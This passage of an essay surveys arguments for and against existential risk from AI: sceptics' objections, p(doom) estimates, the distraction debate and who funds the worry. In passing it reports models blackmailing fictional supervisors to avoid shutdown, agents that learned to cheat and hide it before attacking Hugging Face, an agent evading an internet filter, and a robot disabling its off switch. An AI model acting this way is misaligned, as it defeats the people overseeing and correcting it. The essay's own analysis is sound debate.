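LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a bare objective. He said designers would add safeguards, and would add more if the machine misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen, much as societies pass laws. A penalty of 0.05 points for disabling the switch would fix the example, since the robot would average 0.95 points for tampering and 0.98 for leaving the switch alone. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 10%, leaving the switch alone would average only 0.90 points, and the robot would tamper again. The penalty has to outweigh the benefit of tampering in every situation the robot might meet. LeCun's plan to add safeguards later also works only if the machine lets people add them.

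Russell's example concerns machines that maximise a score, and today's language models may not behave like that. TVW mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Researchers had set up these situations to see what the models would do, and the models may have been imitating the human writing they learned from, which included fiction about machines that fight for survival. In 2023, Ng informally tested GPT-4 by giving it a command that would supposedly start a nuclear war, then asking it to reduce carbon emissions and reminding it that humans caused most of them. GPT-4 never used the command and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. This is reassuring about GPT-4, but it was a much weaker system than those of 2026.

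The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence because nobody was testing for it. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine that has long opposed apocalyptic claims about technology, see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the models had sometimes cheated in training without anyone noticing and been rewarded for it, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its standard safeguards switched off.

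This is a good explanation of the attack, but it does little to support the view that machines without a will are safe. Russell's robot has no will either. If ordinary training can teach a system to break rules and hide what it did, the capability of the next system matters a great deal.

Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. A superintelligent system covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker treats the story as absurd, and it is certainly far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of the future could justify. But in the passage he quotes, the system kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment", not because it lusts for domination. People are in the way of Russell's robot in the same sense.

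### Can present methods get there?

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In talks in 2023, he argued that their mistakes must accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of making an answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 100-token answer would stay right about 90% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

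The formula assumes that a model can never correct its own mistakes. Newer models often do, and they could hardly complete tasks that take people hours if the formula described them well. LeCun also argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a working model of the physical world and must learn about it in some other way. That claim is still unresolved. If he is right, the worry about losing control would apply to whatever kind of system succeeds instead.

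Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is another long-standing critic of language models. In 2022 he pointed out that they failed at sums a small child could do, such as adding one trophy to two. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls arguing at the time that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could add the trophies. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Alexander is an opponent and chose the examples, but they are fair ones, because his prediction about later models came true.

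Pinker also objects more generally that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from mice to people to machines that know everything. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

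Alexander replies by citing a joke paper from 2017 that "proved" machines could never be bigger than humans, because size has many dimensions and a snake is longer than a person but not as tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He also cites research in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests of everything from grammar to programming. So far, then, systems that are better at one thing have tended to be better at most others.

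Alexander's reply refutes the claim that "more intelligent than a human" means nothing, but it does not answer Pinker's point about experiments. A superintelligent system developing a new drug would still have to wait for cells to grow, and could not deduce every result from what it had read. The statistical result also covers only existing systems, on tests that people have thought to write. Alexander accepts that progress will level off at some point, but he sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability.

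### Will the world adapt slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in their newsletter in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that even after someone invents a capable AI system, it will take decades to change the world, as electricity and the internet did. Researchers first develop a method, companies then turn it into useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Each stage has its own pace, so faster research does not necessarily speed up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge, with a growing share of jobs consisting of controlling AI systems.

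They call this the median outcome but give it no probability. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by worsening inequality. They argue that governments should instead make society better able to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. A list of their essays, *The newsletter at a glance*, shows that they have kept to this position. It includes a 2026 essay arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and will not.

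In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander agrees that new technology spreads slowly but expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. He gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of office-type jobs to actually doing half of them. He notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage.

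Slow adoption would give workers and regulators time, but it offers much less protection against a loss of control that begins inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so the attack didn't depend on other industries adopting them. Companies can also use AI systems in their own research long before the rest of the economy changes. Alexander calls the effect of this one of the biggest gaps in his own model, since improvement driven by AI might accelerate sharply or stall for lack of computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends heavily on something like the second outcome. Evidence that AI agents still fail at open-ended research supports their view for now.

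### From superintelligence to extinction

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon's character but rejected his conclusion in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus accepted Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but argued that their training had not made them experts on war or on how the world works outside their field.

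Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or in the near future, though he presumes they will eventually become superintelligent. He argues that even if they were hostile and superintelligent, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human, and he says he has never seen anyone do this with sophistication. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

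Yudkowsky has long replied that an amateur playing the world chess champion can confidently predict who will win without knowing how. The comparison shows that Marcus asks for too much if he wants an exact plan. But chess has fixed rules, and both players start with equal pieces. Against a machine, people would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations, and they live on every continent. A machine could defeat most of them and still fall well short of killing them all.

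In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. According to the Breakthrough Journal, they ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions or billions of people might die. They considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly making huge amounts of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The Breakthrough Journal objects that a machine able to take over so much industry undetected could presumably make more warheads too. This is a weakness in RAND's reasoning, but it hardly helps the sceptics, because a machine with that much industrial power would have several ways to kill people.

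Marcus is right that the last step of the argument is the least developed. That gap matters less to someone who fears a permanent loss of control as much as extinction.

### Probabilities without a basis

The last main objection is to the figures people often give for "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give these figures no weight. In September 2026, when p(doom) had become a common subject of political debate, they reposted the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

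A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by appealing to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no good reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these reveals anything about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

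Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a reliable model of how something works. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by combining a model with past observations, because asteroids are purely physical systems. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop, which leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will use their judgement, but they object when a guess expressed as a percentage is treated as the result of a tested method. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for their evidence. They argue that a government owes people a better justification than someone's intuition when it restricts their freedom, for instance by forbidding companies to release models openly.

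Even people who offer numbers concede much of this. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% risk "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford points out that forecasters normally learn by setting a deadline and waiting to see if they were right, but this is little help when the prediction is that everyone will die. The estimates also vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more.

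The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that "we are clueless". But in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she also says that the superforecasters, who gave extinction a very low probability, are probably closer to the truth. These claims are inconsistent unless she has some further reason for preferring the low estimate.

Aryeh Englander made a related criticism in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can justify a risk estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one of 0.001% either. He objected in particular to the confident claim that restrictions on AI were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. He did not think uncertainty proved the opposite, and he favoured policies that would make sense over a range of possible risks.

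Deep uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the worry, but it does make some policies easier to defend than others. Compulsory reporting of serious incidents imposes little burden, so a government could justify it whether the risk of extinction was 10% or 0.01%. A long ban on advanced AI would give up possible medical and economic benefits, so its supporters need some idea of how large the risk is. The objection from uncertainty is strongest against such restrictive policies, but if the risk is high, they may be the only ones that would work.

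Writers in the Breakthrough Journal would drop extinction as the standard for judging AI risk. They reject p(doom) but expect governments, criminals and others to use AI to do terrible damage. They argue that a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be an unthinkable disaster whether or not anyone survived it.

### What the sceptics concede

Pinker has changed his view more than most. In his September letter, according to IT之家, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He now takes AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. But he still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, and he has not accepted the worry about superintelligence.

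Marcus holds a similar mix of views. He calls much of the talk about extinction absurd, but on regulation he is closer to many of the people he criticises than to the companies. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and in October 2026 he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

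LeCun has changed less. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will shape nearly all the information people receive. He therefore wants many competing systems, with models that anyone can download, whereas someone worried about a runaway machine may want a few closely supervised laboratories. Even if evidence persuaded him that a runaway machine was a danger, he would not necessarily agree to restrict AI to a few laboratories.

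### Two groups who could not persuade each other

If the disagreement came from ignorance of the other side's case, discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the spring of 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes 22 participants. Half were AI experts concerned about the risk, and half were sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, questioned specialists and argued with one another for about eight weeks.

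At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the project, concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views could not explain the gap. With so few participants, the medians are weak evidence of what experts or forecasters in general believe. The failure to converge is more informative, because the participants had agreed to spend weeks trying to understand each other. The researchers later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

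The institute also asked participants to find "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent body such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the question because, although the agents broke into outside computers, companies can still switch such systems off, as Broad and Metz observe.

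The two groups expected fairly similar developments before 2030. They disagreed about what would come later, including how quickly machines would keep improving once they matched people, and how hard it would be to kill or permanently subdue humanity. These differences rested on a disagreement about which side bore the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that extinction within decades was an extraordinary claim, since most change is gradual and people usually adapt to it. The concerned group thought it more extraordinary to assume that people could create something more intelligent than themselves and remain safely in charge. A few years of test results do little to settle the dispute, because both sides can reconcile them with their views.

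The gap was much smaller over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the participants' forecasts for the next thousand years. For a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could go terribly wrong, but expected their descendants to have much longer to deal with it.

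## Is the worry a distraction, or a product of money and interests?

Some critics focus on the effects of warnings about superintelligence, and on who promotes them, more than on whether the danger is real. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, or that it has spread because rich donors pay for it and AI companies profit from it. Either criticism could be right or wrong whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

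A roofer who says that a roof is about to collapse has an interest in being believed. That gives the owner good reason to discount his word, but someone still has to inspect the roof to find out whether it is sound. A person's interests therefore matter most when others have only that person's word to go on, as with Jacob Coxon's claim about what his colleagues privately believed and most estimates of p(doom). Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching robot is different because, no matter who paid Russell, anyone can check the reasoning.

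### The distraction argument

FLI's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticised the letter within three days in a statement published by DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They wrote that people and companies were already causing harm with AI, and listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In their view, FLI's longtermism had led it to steer the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

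They also objected that describing a program as a mind shifts the blame from the company to its product. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for people already affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering violent material. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

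The four critics went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of these harms. FLI had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and the critics themselves agreed with its recommendation to label synthetic media. But the letter left out the exploited workers and the artists.

Philip Ball, a science writer, revived the argument six days after Coxon's posts. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) listed fraud, sexual images of children, copyright breaches and political deepfakes as dangers that urgently needed laws. Ball cited Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who thought that talk of existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen, intentionally or not. Ball thought that Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger were sincere. He blamed journalists for not asking Hubinger how he arrived at a 10% risk of extinction.

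Ball's best example was the attack on Hugging Face. Many reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball is right that a story about a rebellious machine can make a security failure look like nobody's fault. But that story did not protect OpenAI for long, since members of Congress were soon asking about the attack.

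### An experiment with headlines

If people can only worry about so much, reading about extinction should leave them less worried about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

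One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

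The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Participants in the largest experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects by chance even if none were real, so researchers apply a stricter threshold. The drop narrowly missed the stricter one. In the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, too little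 to distinguish from no change. The drop was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about present harms, but they can't show what months of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators.

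Warnings about extinction have sometimes failed to distract the public from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that such messages had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists focused on AI safety. Their study came ten months before Coxon resigned, so its findings may no longer hold.

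### Legislators and funders

The strongest version of the distraction argument is about institutions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke it into premises and found most of them unsupported. Risto Uuk works for FLI, which is a reason to be wary, but readers can check the laws the paper cites. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The paper also relied on a 2023 post by Erich Grunewald on a forum for effective altruists, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, as evidence that interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown.

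Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read the same history differently. They point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center also helped to draft SB 1047, and they cite critics who say that such bills steer American debate towards speculative threats and away from present ones. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil are less convincing when they claim that Elon Musk's alliance with Trump, and Vice-President Vance's ties to investors, moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, because Trump and Vance had begun 2025 by turning away from AI safety.

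Neither side can show what would have happened without the warnings. A legislature that passes eight bills on deepfakes and two on catastrophic risk has not ignored deepfakes, but it might otherwise have passed ten on deepfakes. Attention can also spread from one subject to the other, as when a politician alarmed about extinction starts asking what else AI companies have been doing.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the case that best fits the distraction argument, because it dropped bias as a subject in 2025 while keeping loss of control. But the change came a few weeks after Trump returned to office, so a wish to stay on good terms with Washington may explain it better than fear of extinction.

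Even if distraction were common, it would be a reason to divide attention more fairly, not evidence that superintelligence is safe. When a 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why anyone had to choose between short-term and long-term risks. Some remedies can address both, such as an independent audit that looks for bias and dangerous abilities, but a grant-maker with one grant left has to choose.

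### The donors

Much of the money for work on existential risk from AI has come from people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of its members concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good than almost anything else, and that AI was one of the most likely causes.

Funding grew quickly after FLI's $7 million programme of 2015. Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a centre for security and technology at Georgetown University. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that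 year, partly for work on AI. The fund dissolved that November, when his exchange went bankrupt.

According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave far more that year, in cryptocurrency that FLI valued at about $665 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors across the movement spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously.

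This money clearly helped the worry to spread. It paid researchers and helped train people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Open Philanthropy also funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced some of the evidence about what experts believe, and that is a reason to examine their methods carefully. But the Forecasting Research Institute also published the superforecasters' very low estimate of the risk, which sceptics have quoted.

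### A community with shared assumptions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how this money and these ideas produced an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her choices is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

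Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that hold the AI safety community together. Web forums and career advice bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs. Forecasting turns beliefs about the future into numbers that members can compare. Research papers circulate on the forums, and prize competitions reward work on questions the community considers important. They argue that these activities fuse moral convictions with factual claims, so outsiders need to understand the culture before they can evaluate the claims.

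Prizes can also reward dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its staff's views on the risk from AI. But the staff chose the questions and judged the answers, so a critic who thought the questions misguided had little chance of winning.

Agreement among researchers should carry less weight when they share a culture. If ten researchers reach the same conclusion after examining a problem separately, their agreement is strong evidence, but it is much weaker if they all learned the argument from the same forum and were hired partly because they accepted it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual system, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths.

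Independent checking is one of those strengths. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations. With only ten papers, classified by one person, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The sample also does not show whether other fields do better.

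The community cannot account for all of the concern. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. Hinton and Bengio also became worried only after distinguished careers in the mainstream of the field. They may have learned some of the arguments from the community, but it did not train them or decide whether they got a job.

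### Paid messages on both sides

Campaigners have recently started paying to reach ordinary people. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a 2026 event in Berkeley for the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make online videos. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a topic that covered job losses as well as catastrophe. FLI had funded 30 media projects since the previous year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total from the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million from a single paid collaboration.

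People who watch videos about AI risk are not necessarily persuaded by them. Even Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone. Trying to attract viewers can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

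The other side has bought influence through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump call the safety campaigners "doomers" who hold back American progress. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

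Both sides have so much money behind them that anyone who rejected claims because of their funding would have to reject the claim that AI might cause extinction as well as the claim that fearing this is foolish.

### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

AI companies could gain from warnings about their own products in two ways. Describing a machine as powerful enough to end civilisation could help sell it by making it seem valuable. Fear could also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng made the second charge in 2023, when he accused some large companies of encouraging fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

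In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes a version of the charge that does not require anyone to lie. He argues that technology companies have for years promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. This fits his view that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But it also makes the charge very hard to test, because if sincere and insincere warnings both count as evidence that the industry invented the story, no insider’s warning could count against it.

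The charge about rules is easier to check, and some evidence supports it. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license developers of the most capable models. OpenAI could afford the lawyers and tests a licence would require, but a new competitor might not. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction, which strengthened the case for strict regulation.

The charge that AI companies want to use regulation against their rivals fits their response to actual bills less well. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared small rivals and burdened the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's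 AI law. This record looks more like the ordinary self-interest of companies that want credit for supporting regulation while avoiding most of its burdens.

The idea that the warnings are advertising has similar problems. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. Telling customers that a product might kill them is an unusual way to sell it, and it invites scrutiny from regulators. OpenAI's behaviour towards its own staff is also hard to explain on this view, because a company that wanted alarming stories for publicity would have no reason to silence the people best able to tell them. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety concerns to the authorities.

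Delays at OpenAI offer evidence both for and against the view that safety concerns are marketing. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and the decision did bring a modest program heavy coverage before OpenAI released it in full that November. The wide pause that OpenAI announced in September 2026, after one of its agents got around an internet filter, is harder to explain as marketing because it interrupted work on the company's most capable models and drew attention to a failure of its controls.

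People who resign to give a warning usually lose by it, at least at first. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Hinton left a senior position at Google. Some who resign later become famous or work at organisations funded by the same donors, so they still have interests, though no longer the company's.

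The best reason to doubt that the AI industry invented the worry is that the worry is older. Turing and Wiener had both voiced it by 1960, while OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The worry was also part of the reason both companies were started, since their founders wanted to make advanced AI safe and thought they should help build it.

The resulting close ties are a problem in themselves. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded campaigners against extinction risk since the early days, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz also invested. The super PACs therefore accuse the safety movement of seeking rules that would favour Anthropic. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he told the Inquirer that many of them may be "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose remedies that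 would hurt them.

Interests therefore explain people's preferred remedies better than they explain the worry itself. Dario Amodei was writing about AI accidents in 2016, five years before he had a company to protect. His opposition to a complete halt is what one would expect from the head of a company that a halt would ruin. He may still be right, but his position needs a supporting argument. Claims from people who dismiss the danger also need to be judged on the evidence. Yann LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 to 2025, but whether he is right about language models depends on how the models perform.

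### Attempts to join safety and ethics

Some researchers think the dispute over whether the worry is a distraction comes partly from defining AI safety too narrowly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that treating safety as a project to prevent extinction keeps out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the risk of extinction resist safety measures they might otherwise support.

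Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used their review of 383 papers to show that AI safety is already a broader field than its reputation suggests. Most of the research they found resembles safety work in aviation or medicine, where engineers try to stop a system from failing when conditions change or someone attacks it. Some problems matter on every timescale, such as an operator being unable to correct a system, whether it sorts job applications or tries to seize power. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want researchers to keep studying existential risk as one concern among many, and they expect newcomers to examine it from fresh angles.

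The review connects the worry to engineering better than it does to AI ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not search for words such as "fair" or "bias", so they were likely to find a lot about reliability and miss much of the work on discrimination that Gebru and her colleagues had in mind.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes a definition of AI safety that would include that work. A project would qualify if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems, so a study of racist lending software would count as much as a study of off switches. The paper also presents evidence that members of the AI safety community often speak and act as if the field were narrower than this. A wider definition might help an ethics researcher get a safety grant, but it would not determine how grant-makers should divide their money.

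The two groups show some signs of contact. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a yearly conference for both, where Bo and colleagues recruited most of the 93 researchers they surveyed in 2026. Participants broadly agreed that the field needed more evidence about how AI affects people. But the technical researchers tended to place less value on studies of human subjects, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. Most participants had chosen to attend a joint conference, so the gap is probably wider among researchers who don't.

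Political money may be widening the divide. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.
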